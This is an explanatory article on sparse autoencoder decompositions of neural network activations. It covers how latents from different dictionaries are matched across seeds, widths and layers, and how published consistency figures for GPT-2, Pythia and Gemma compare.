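# Translating between decompositions of one neural network: feature matching, stitching and meta-dictionaries

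## What is a decomposition of a network's activations, and why are there several?

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or a piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, and an image model does the same for every patch of the picture. This list is the layer's activation for that token or patch. It is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms people can follow. To do this they need to break activations into meaningful parts, and a decomposition is a rule for doing so. The usual tool for producing one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions.

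Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network often learn different sets of features. Researchers relate the two sets by pairing up features, moving features from one set to the other, or decomposing the features themselves. It is less clear what success at this would prove. The two decompositions might be one description in two notations, or they might disagree in ways that the translation leaves out. Philosophers of science have a similar problem with pairs of theories, and they use the term "intertheoretic reduction" for deriving one theory's claims from another.

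### Why single neurons are a poor unit

The simplest way to decompose an activation is to read its entries one at a time. In many layers each entry is the output of a single neuron, and researchers at first hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, but often it does not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes two such neurons, which are called polysemantic. One, in the vision model Inception v1, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The other, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

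The standard explanation of why one neuron can respond to unrelated features comes from Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature has its own direction and few features are present in any one input, the overlapping directions seldom interfere with each other, so the layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Each neuron then responds to every feature whose direction has a component along its axis, whether or not those features are related. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that this arrangement suits rare features, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less.

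A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with one neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although nothing is in superposition. No choice of directions can separate A from B, because the activation is the same for both, so SAEs, which only address superposition, cannot resolve this ambiguity.

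### How a sparse autoencoder works

Write $x$ for an activation. An SAE processes it in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + W_{dec}\,z = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ belongs to one latent, the SAE's basic unit. The encoder takes the dot product of that row with the activation, adds a constant, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most values to zero. The result is the code $z$, a list of non-negative strengths, one per latent. The second line is the decoder. It scales each active latent's decoder direction $d_i$ by its strength $z_i$, then adds these together with a constant vector to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The set of all decoder directions is the SAE's dictionary.

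Training adjusts all these weights to reduce a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second term, $S$ grows as the code becomes less sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Some versions add a third term that revives latents that have stopped activating.

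The sparsity term is essential because a dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so the same activation can be written as a sum of them in infinitely many ways. Requiring few active latents narrows the choice. Finding the sparsest sum exactly is computationally intractable in general, so an SAE approximates it with a single pass through the encoder. Bricken and colleagues preferred this weaker method partly because a stronger algorithm might recover structure from the activations that the network itself cannot use.

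The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the strengths (the L1 penalty), which has the side effect of shrinking every strength towards zero.
- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to 16 million latents on GPT-4, keeps the *k* largest values for each activation, zeroes the rest and so needs no penalty.
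- A JumpReLU SAE, the design that Rajamanoharan and colleagues put forward in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it and penalises the number of active latents directly.

Four quantities describe any of these dictionaries. Width is the number of latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on one activation. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average activation. The seed is the number that determines the random initial weights.

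The first three depend on each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight ReLU dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 and the same sparsity penalty. L0 stayed between 35 and 44, while the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. A TopK dictionary has exactly the L0 its designer chose, but a JumpReLU dictionary can miss its target. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), noise added before the threshold reduced L0 to as low as 122 against a target of 256, and explained variance tended to rise with L0 (correlation 0.75). Two dictionaries can therefore differ in quality simply because one has more active latents.

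A better score also doesn't always mean a better decomposition. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per activation could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent, but it would have no structure and explain nothing.

### The hope for canonical units

SAE latents look like better units than neurons. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), many are substantially more monosemantic (closer to having one meaning), and some causally influence what the model does. Early results of this kind encouraged hopes of finding a complete set of features. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*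 (2023), Cunningham and colleagues presented their method as a possible step towards "enumerative safety", which aims to list all of a model's features in order to guarantee that it will not, for instance, deceive.

Leask and colleagues made the hope more precise. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no alternative versions), complete (it leaves no feature out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). A guarantee based on a list of features needs the list to be complete. Uniqueness matters because two analysts with different lists might reach different verdicts on the same model.

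In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team but writing for himself, separated a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all features that way. He thought the evidence for the weak version was good. The strong version, together with the assumption that every direction has one meaning a person can grasp, implies that a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the model completely. Smith doubted this on several grounds. Everyday concepts have no obvious smallest size, since "dog" may be one concept or a bundle of breeds. A network might also keep an internal variable, like the counter in a program's loop, that plays a definite role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. And some knowledge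 may exist only in how the network behaves, with no direction representing it.

In the discussion below the post, Smith wrote that a wide enough or well enough tuned SAE ought to converge on the true set of features if there were one, which would support the opposing view. He knew of no evidence of this, even in toy models. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he should have been more confident, and that SAEs are useful as an approximation and a tool for exploring rather than as a search for a model's "ground truth" variables. Bricken and colleagues had stayed agnostic on whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the reappearance of similar features in separately trained models as a sign that models are made of features.

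### Two sources of difference

Some differences between dictionaries are trivial. The latents of an SAE have no inherent order, so reordering them, along with their encoder rows and decoder directions, gives a dictionary that computes the same function.

A more serious difference comes from the seed, which sets the random weights that training starts from. Training then adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss. The SAE loss is nonconvex and has many local optima, where any small change to the weights raises the loss, and different starting weights can lead to different optima. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give this as the reason for the low overlap they measured between runs that differed only in seed, which was 30% of latents for one large dictionary.

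Dictionary width is the other source of multiple decompositions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing width on one layer and compared how they represented base64, a scheme for writing data as a string of letters and digits. In the dictionary with 512 latents, a single latent covered all base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. They call this feature splitting. It suggests that a narrow dictionary is a coarse summary of a wide one, in which case choosing the "correct" width would not be very important.

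Their own data complicated that view, since latents at one width sometimes both split and merge to form those at the next. Leask and colleagues have since argued that many latents in wide dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones. A small example, which Smith sketched and Leask and colleagues developed, shows why this happens.

Suppose a network represents coloured shapes. There are three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle), and each of these six properties has its own direction. For simplicity, the directions are perpendicular and of length one. The activation for a blue square is the "blue" direction plus the "square" direction. One dictionary has six latents, one per property, and uses two of them for each object. Another has nine latents, one for each colour-shape pair, such as "blue square", and uses one of them for each object.

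| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active on a blue square | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths (L1) | 2 | √2, about 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every object perfectly, so they differ only in the sparsity term. If that term counts active latents, it is half as large for the nine-latent dictionary. If it sums their strengths, it is still smaller, because a "blue square" direction of length one needs a strength of √2 to reach the full activation, while separate "blue" and "square" latents need a total of 2. The loss is therefore lower for the combinations than for the six properties that the network, by assumption, uses. But combinations need more latents. Ten colours and ten shapes would take 20 latents as separate properties and 100 as pairs, so the problem grows with the dictionary's width.

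Now suppose a TopK dictionary has nine latents, two of which can be active at a time. It could reach zero error by learning the nine pairings, or by learning the six properties with three latents left over. Both solutions would have the same loss, so which one training finds could depend on the seed.

### What a translation might preserve

A translation is an explicit rule that turns one dictionary's code for an activation into another's. It might preserve the reconstruction, the correspondence of latents, or the effect of editing a latent, and preserving one does not guarantee preserving the others.

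Reconstruction is the least demanding test, and the two dictionaries of coloured shapes score the same on it. With real dictionaries, even this test depends on how one measures the quality of the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their largest SAE. The result scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% is the damage from setting the activations to zero and 100% is no damage. But with the same substitution, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

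Correspondence also requires each latent in one dictionary to have a recognisable counterpart in the other. "Blue square" has no counterpart among the six latents. A rule can still translate it into "blue" and "square" together, but this maps one latent to two, so a one-to-one pairing fails.

Editing a latent means changing its strength and running the rest of the network on the altered activation. With six latents, setting "blue" to zero turns a blue square into a square with no colour. With nine latents, setting "blue square" to zero removes the shape as well. We can still turn the blue square red by switching off "blue square" and switching on "red square". But no setting of the nine strengths yields a colourless square, because each of the nine directions contains colour and shape in equal amounts, and so does any sum of them. Both dictionaries can represent every object the network has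 seen, but they allow different interventions.

Latents that seem to match can also differ in their effects. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two language models that differed only in their random seeds, looking at when each latent fires and which next tokens it makes more or less likely. In the most extreme pair, both latents fire on "pone", the abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the next token are negatively correlated. Both still strongly promote the full stop that comes next in such citations, and they differ over tokens that were already very unlikely. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the effects by the tokens that actually followed, similarity in activations mostly matched similarity in effects. However, their models had only one layer, so a latent's effect on the output was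 easy to read off. In a deeper network, later layers can further process the difference between two latents before it reaches the output.

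## How are the latents of two dictionaries matched?

Comparing two dictionaries latent by latent requires a rule for matching the latents in one to those in the other. Latents can't be matched by position because they have no inherent order, and two runs could store identical latents in different positions.

A latent's scale is partly arbitrary as well. In a ReLU SAE, doubling a latent's encoder row and constant doubles its strength, and halving its decoder direction then keeps the reconstruction the same. The same holds for a JumpReLU SAE if the latent's threshold also doubles. In a TopK SAE, rescaling one latent can change which latents are among the *k* largest. Paulo and Belrose point out that the standard training recipe avoids the issue by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one.

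A matching rule should ignore the order and scale of the latents. As a sanity check, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, copies an SAE, then shuffles the copy's latents and rescales them so that each one still adds exactly the same vector to the reconstruction. A sound matching procedure has to pair each latent in the copy with its original.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

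The simplest rule pairs each latent with the latent in the other dictionary whose decoder direction is most similar. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing by the vectors' lengths removes any effect of scale.

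In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask explain why they use the decoder and not the encoder, following a suggestion by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. An encoder row must detect its feature without responding to overlapping features, so it depends on the rest of the dictionary. The decoder direction determines what the latent adds to the activation, and therefore its effect on later layers.

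The nearest-neighbour rule is many-to-one, so several latents can have the same nearest neighbour, while others are not the nearest neighbour of any latent. The result also depends on which dictionary one starts from. Bussmann and Leask got 1,536 best cosines when they matched a dictionary of 1,536 latents to one of 768, and would have got 768 by starting from the smaller dictionary.

A one-to-one rule gives every latent its own partner. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems such as allocating workers to jobs. Let the columns of $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the decoder directions of the two dictionaries, scaled to length one. The algorithm finds the permutation matrix $P$ (a reordering) that maximises

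$$\mathrm{tr}(P^\top D_1^\top D_2),$$

which is the sum of the cosines of all the pairs. If one SAE is a shuffled copy of the other, this recovers the shuffle.

A small example shows how the rules can disagree. Dictionary A has two latents, dictionary B has two latents, and their decoder cosines are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1 and leaves B2 unused. Greedy pairing matches the two latents with the highest cosine, removes both and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. With a threshold of 0.7, A2 is then an orphan, Paulo and Belrose's original word for a latent without a close counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65, and leaves no orphans. Compared with greedy pairing, A1's cosine is 0.1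 lower and A2's is 0.55 higher.

The Hungarian algorithm maximises the total cosine, which doesn't always minimise the number of orphans. Suppose matching A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives cosines of 0.99 and 0.45, while matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.71 and 0.72. The algorithm would choose the first matching, because its total is 1.44 against 1.43, and leave A2 an orphan, although both cosines in the second are above 0.7.

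When two dictionaries have the same width and differ only in seed, the choice between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian pairing seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose found that the two rules gave essentially the same fraction of shared latents, and that Hungarian pairing matched most latents to their nearest neighbour. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the sets of latents matched by each rule. The latents in both sets made up 97.8% of those in at least one. They use nearest neighbours because this takes much less computation and scores each latent separately.

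The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching matters more when the dictionaries differ in width. If a wide dictionary has three base64 latents and a narrow one has only one, a one-to-one rule can pair only one of the three with it, while the nearest-neighbour rule can match all three to it. Li also tries replacing a latent with several from the other dictionary. One method selects up to eight latents, choosing at each step the one that brings their sum closest to the original latent's contribution. Another fits a weighted sum of all the latents in the other dictionary.

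### Checking when latents fire

Decoder cosine doesn't measure when a latent fires, which depends on its encoder row. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs start training with matching encoder and decoder weights, but these can diverge during training. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows, and count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. When the two runs gave a latent different partners, both cosines were usually low.

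Even the encoder row is only an indirect guide to a latent's behaviour. A more direct check is to run both SAEs on the same data and compare the two latents' activations on every token. Bricken and colleagues used a measure of this kind to find similar latents. Bussmann and Leask found that, for similar latents, such a measure correlated highly with the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, so they used the cosine, which takes much less compute.

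Li shows that matching by decoder cosine can pair latents that behave differently. Li copies a trained SAE, keeping every decoder direction but redistributing the encoder rows among the latents. Each latent in the copy has a decoder cosine of 1 with its original but fires on different tokens. None of these pairs passed Li's test of whether removing one latent changes the network's output in nearly the same way as removing the other.

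Li combines direction and behaviour in one number, the layer error. It compares the vectors that the two latents add to the activations at the SAE's own layer. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the lists of their strengths over all the tokens in a set of images, and $d$ and $d'$ their decoder directions, both of length one. The layer error is the total squared difference between their contributions, divided by the squared size of the first latent's contributions. Expanding the square gives

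$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where

- $c$ is the decoder cosine,
- $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of strengths, $z$ and $z'$,
- $r$ is the length of $z'$ divided by the length of $z$.

The error is zero only if all three equal 1. Decoder cosine measures only $c$, so a pair can have a decoder cosine of 1 and still have a large layer error.

### Scores for a whole dictionary

After matching, researchers usually summarise the similarity of two dictionaries in a single number. The oldest of these summaries in the SAE literature is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), the average over dictionary A of each latent's best cosine in dictionary B:

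$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i} \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

Early experiments used MMCS on toy data whose true features were known, as in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a post replicating work from the AI safety company Conjecture. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used best cosines to compare SAEs across seeds and training methods. It also compared each latent with its closest neighbour in its own dictionary, as a rough measure of feature splitting. MMCS is asymmetric, like the nearest-neighbour rule. In the example above, it is (0.9 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875 from A to B and (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 from B to A.

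Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a one-to-one alternative, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of the same width $n$ it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i \cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one. In the example the score is 1.65/2 = 0.825, in both directions. Its maximum of 1 means that the two dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their latents, which is the standard of consistency that Song and colleagues set out to measure.

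Because the score uses an absolute value, two latents pointing in exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. Song and colleagues took the score from independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals. Ignoring sign is less natural for SAEs, whose latents cannot have negative strengths, so a latent that can only add a direction cannot replace one that can only add its opposite.

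To check the score, Song and colleagues generated data from 16 known directions in an 8-dimensional space, with three active at a time. They trained several SAEs on this data and measured how well the SAEs agreed with each other and how well they recovered the true directions. The two measures followed the same trend and ended at similar values. This is some evidence that agreement between runs can be a proxy for accuracy, at least when the dictionary has as many latents as there are true features. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. If every run learned the nine colour-shape pairs from the earlier example, PW-MCC would be 1 even though the network, by assumption, represents six separate properties.

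An average also doesn't show how the similarities are distributed. A PW-MCC of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.8, or that half have a cosine of 1 and half 0.6. Many papers therefore report the share of latents whose match has a cosine above a threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues extend this to many runs. They train one anchor SAE and $N$ others that differ only in seed, and estimate each anchor latent's reappearance probability as the fraction of the $N$ runs that contain a latent whose cosine with the anchor latent is at least 0.7.

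### Where the 0.7 threshold comes from

Bussmann and Leask introduced the 0.7 threshold to identify which latents of a wider dictionary would bring new information to a narrower one. They added the 1,536 latents of one GPT-2 dictionary to a 768-latent dictionary, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. Latents with low best cosines mostly reduced the error, and latents with high ones mostly increased it, because the narrower dictionary already covered what they represent. The switch from reducing to increasing the error came at around 0.7. They describe the value as "chosen somewhat arbitrarily" and note that it is close to 0.707, the cosine of 45 degrees, above which two vectors are more aligned than perpendicular.

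The threshold separated the two groups imperfectly. Of the 657 latents at or below 0.7, 628 reduced the error, as expected. Of the 879 above it, only 598 increased the error, so about a third of the supposedly redundant latents improved the reconstruction. In the later paper, Leask and colleagues kept 0.7 for GPT-2 but used 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, based on exploratory analysis. A latent with a best cosine of 0.5 would therefore count as new in GPT-2 but redundant in Gemma 2 2B.

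Gerasimov and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.7 to judge whether two runs with different seeds found the same latent, as do Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov and colleagues took the value from Leask and colleagues, who used it to judge whether adding a latent duplicates information. The main argument for a cut-off between seeds is that the cosines form two groups. Paulo and Belrose found one cluster of close matches and another of nearly unrelated pairs. The research update *Sparse autoencoder features are bimodal* reports peaks near 0.3 and 1, with the lower group distributed like the best cosines of random vectors. If few latents fall between the peaks, moving the threshold slightly has little effect.

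The cosine expected by chance also depends on the model. A random direction's best cosine with $F$ random latents in $d$ dimensions is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln F / d}$, so it rises with the number of latents and falls with the number of dimensions. With 16,384 latents in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, it is about 0.16. A match at 0.7 is therefore far above chance, although being above chance is a weak requirement.

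Li's layer error shows that a decoder cosine of 0.7 is too low to treat two latents as interchangeable. For a given decoder cosine $c$, the error is smallest when the two latents fire on the same tokens in the same proportions ($\rho = 1$) and their strengths have the ratio $r = c$. It is then $1 - c^2$. At $c = 0.7$ this is 0.51, so even under ideal conditions the partner fails to reproduce about half of the latent's squared contribution. Li counts two contributions as nearly the same if the error is at most 0.25, which requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.87. When Li fitted thresholds to predict which matched latents have nearly the same effect on a vision model's output, the best values were 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine. These thresholds depend on the 0.25 limit, which Li chose.

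### Matching across layers

Researchers also match latents between different layers of one network, to see how many layers a feature persists through and where it changes. This is harder than matching across seeds, because the two SAEs reconstruct different activations. It is still feasible because each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar activations.

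Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match latents across layers without running any data through the network. They find the one-to-one pairing that minimises the squared distance between the two SAEs' parameters. They used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2. Matching on the decoder directions alone worked about as well as matching on all the parameters, but matching on the encoder rows alone worked poorly.

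Squared distance, unlike cosine, depends on the vectors' lengths. Activations and SAE thresholds grow through the network, but the decoder directions stay about the same length. Balagansky and colleagues therefore rescale each latent before matching, a step they call parameter folding. For a latent with threshold $\theta$, they multiply the decoder direction by $\theta$, divide the encoder row and its constant by $\theta$, and set the threshold to 1, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged.

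If the decoder directions have length one before folding, the squared distance between two folded directions with thresholds $\theta$ and $\theta'$ is $\theta^2 + \theta'^2 - 2\theta\theta'\cos$. Since the pairing uses every latent exactly once, the first two terms add up to the same total for every pairing. Minimising the total squared distance therefore maximises the sum of $\theta\theta'\cos$, so latents with high thresholds count for more than they would in a plain cosine matching.

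Balagansky and colleagues had a language model compare existing text descriptions of the paired latents and judge whether they meant the same thing. Folding improved the results. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, but the number rose after the tenth layer. From there, similarity declined gradually with distance between layers and remained significant for about five layers. The researchers also skipped a layer by reordering one layer's code to match the next layer's latents and decoding it with the next layer's decoder. This did little damage to the model's predictions beyond the tenth layer.

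They attribute the poor results in the early layers to differences in sparsity. The L0 of their SAEs varies between 59 and 141 over the first five layers, and choosing SAEs with more similar L0 improved the reconstruction. They also acknowledge that some latents have no one-to-one counterpart in another layer.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that decoder directions are a poor basis for matching latents from distant layers, because each SAE learned its directions to reconstruct a different set of activations. They represent a latent by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, each weighted by its share of the total strength. To compare latents from two layers, they take the model's activations on both latents' tokens at one of the layers, which places all the tokens in the same space.

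The distance between two latents is then the cheapest way to turn one weighted set of points into the other, as if moving piles of earth. Mathematicians call this optimal transport, and the cost the Wasserstein distance:

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, C_{pq}$$

$C_{pq}$ is the cost of moving weight from point $p$ to point $q$, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount moved, where the amounts must add up to the weights of both latents. Suppose one latent has half its weight on each of two tokens, the other has all its weight on a third token, and the costs of moving to it are 0.2 and 0.6. The distance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Two latents that never fire on the same token can still be close if they fire in similar contexts, whereas correlating their strengths token by token would show no relationship. Each latent is matched to its nearest neighbour under this distance.

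Cao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B against the method of Balagansky and colleagues and against Feature Flow, which uses decoder cosine. They sampled 100 pairs of latents for each combination of layers. A language model described each latent from the tokens that activate it, then judged whether the two descriptions in each pair were similar. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged similar.

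| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Feature Flow | Balagansky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The advantage is large on Gemma 2 and small on GPT-2, where several of the differences are within the margin of error. For distant layers, even the best method found a similar latent no more than about a third of the time.

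The test may favour optimal transport, because the language model's descriptions and the method's matches are based on the same kind of information, the tokens that activate each latent. When Cao and colleagues instead replaced latents with their matches and measured the reconstruction and the model's predictions, the methods performed almost equally well. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2, for example, the prediction loss was 2.74784 with optimal transport, 2.74781 with the method of Balagansky and colleagues and 2.74774 with Feature Flow.

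Another of their tests compares latents by activity rather than by written descriptions. Some latents in Gemma 2 respond to particular additions, such as sums whose first number is 5, and their activity on all 100 sums of two single digits shows which of these sums each one responds to. Volunteers who did not know which method had produced each match compared these patterns for 100 latents from one layer, and ranked optimal transport substantially higher than the other matching methods.

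Paulo and Belrose think the successful matches that Balagansky and colleagues found in Gemma probably depend on the SAEs sharing a random seed. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Latent 500 in one layer's SAE would therefore have begun training with the same weights as latent 500 in the next layer's. If training changed the two in similar ways, they could end up alike partly because they started alike, and SAEs with different seeds might match less well.

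As a baseline, Balagansky and colleagues paired latents by position, without reordering them, and found that the parameters differed greatly. This suggests that the shared starting weights did not keep most latents aligned. A minority could still have stayed in place, and a shared start might also influence which of the many possible solutions each SAE reaches.

The tests by Cao and colleagues can't settle the matter. Their Gemma SAEs also come from Gemma Scope, and on these the method of Balagansky and colleagues matched neighbouring layers much worse than on GPT-2 SAEs. But the Gemma SAEs reconstruct what a single block adds to the residual stream, while the GPT-2 SAEs reconstruct the stream itself, so the seed isn't the only difference between the two tests. A direct test would be to retrain one layer's SAE with a new seed and match it again with the SAE of the neighbouring layer.

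## How many latents reappear when only the random seed changes?

The simplest way to isolate the effect of the seed is to train the same SAE several times on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. Three studies of language models have done this, and their headline figures look very different. In the first, two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents, or 30% for a larger model. In the second, matched latents had an average cosine of about 0.80. In the third, a latent had an average 75% chance of reappearing in another run.

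### Three measurements

Paulo and Belrose first compared two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both decompose the output of the sixth layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Their matching rule compares both encoder rows and decoder directions, and by that rule the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared only 30%.

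They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia. Compared with one other run, 58% of a dictionary's latents were orphans, and about 35% had no counterpart in any of the eight other runs. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight, so the orphans must be largely the same latents in every comparison. The share of orphans fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would stay unique however many runs one added, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

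Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each has 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on 1 billion tokens. On average, a latent from the anchor dictionary reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 runs. The average share of the anchor's latents with a match in another run is therefore also about 75%, compared with 42% for Pythia.

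They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%, here four runs or fewer. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable, and relatively few reappeared in around half of the runs. Their comparison of layers and widths gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and width. They don't explain the difference, so the shares could be off by several percentage points.

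Song and colleagues measured consistency with PW-MCC, the average cosine similarity under the best one-to-one matching. Their TopK dictionaries, all trained on 500 million tokens, had a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia 160M (layer 8, 16,384 latents, three runs) and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B (layer 12, 65,536 latents, two runs). These are best-case figures, because they reported the highest PW-MCC across several sparsity settings for each type of SAE.

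### Reconciling the figures

The average cosine between latents and their best partners can be higher than the fraction of latents that reappear. If 70% of latents have a match with a cosine of 0.95 and the other 30% have a best partner at 0.45, the average is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80. Only 70% of the latents pass a threshold of 0.7, but the other 30% still add 0.135 to the average.

The published counts for Pythia give a rough range for the share of latents with a match at cosine 0.7. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from two runs by cosine, and 13,640 of 16,383 pairs (83%) were above 0.58, so at most 83% can have reached 0.7. If this pair of runs had the average PW-MCC of 0.82, at most about 4,800 of those 13,640 pairs could have been below 0.7, even if every other pair had the highest cosine its group allows. At least 54% of latents would then have had a match at 0.7.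 The 75% for GPT-2 is inside this range, so the two studies are compatible.

The figures of 42% and 30% are below it. The table shows how the set-ups differ.

| Study | Activations | Width | Tokens | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP output | 32,768 | 8 billion | Share with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | about 131,000 | not compared here | Same | 30% |
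| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream | 16,384 | 500 million | Mean decoder cosine | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 65,536 | 500 million | Mean decoder cosine | 0.79 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 1 billion | Mean share with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |

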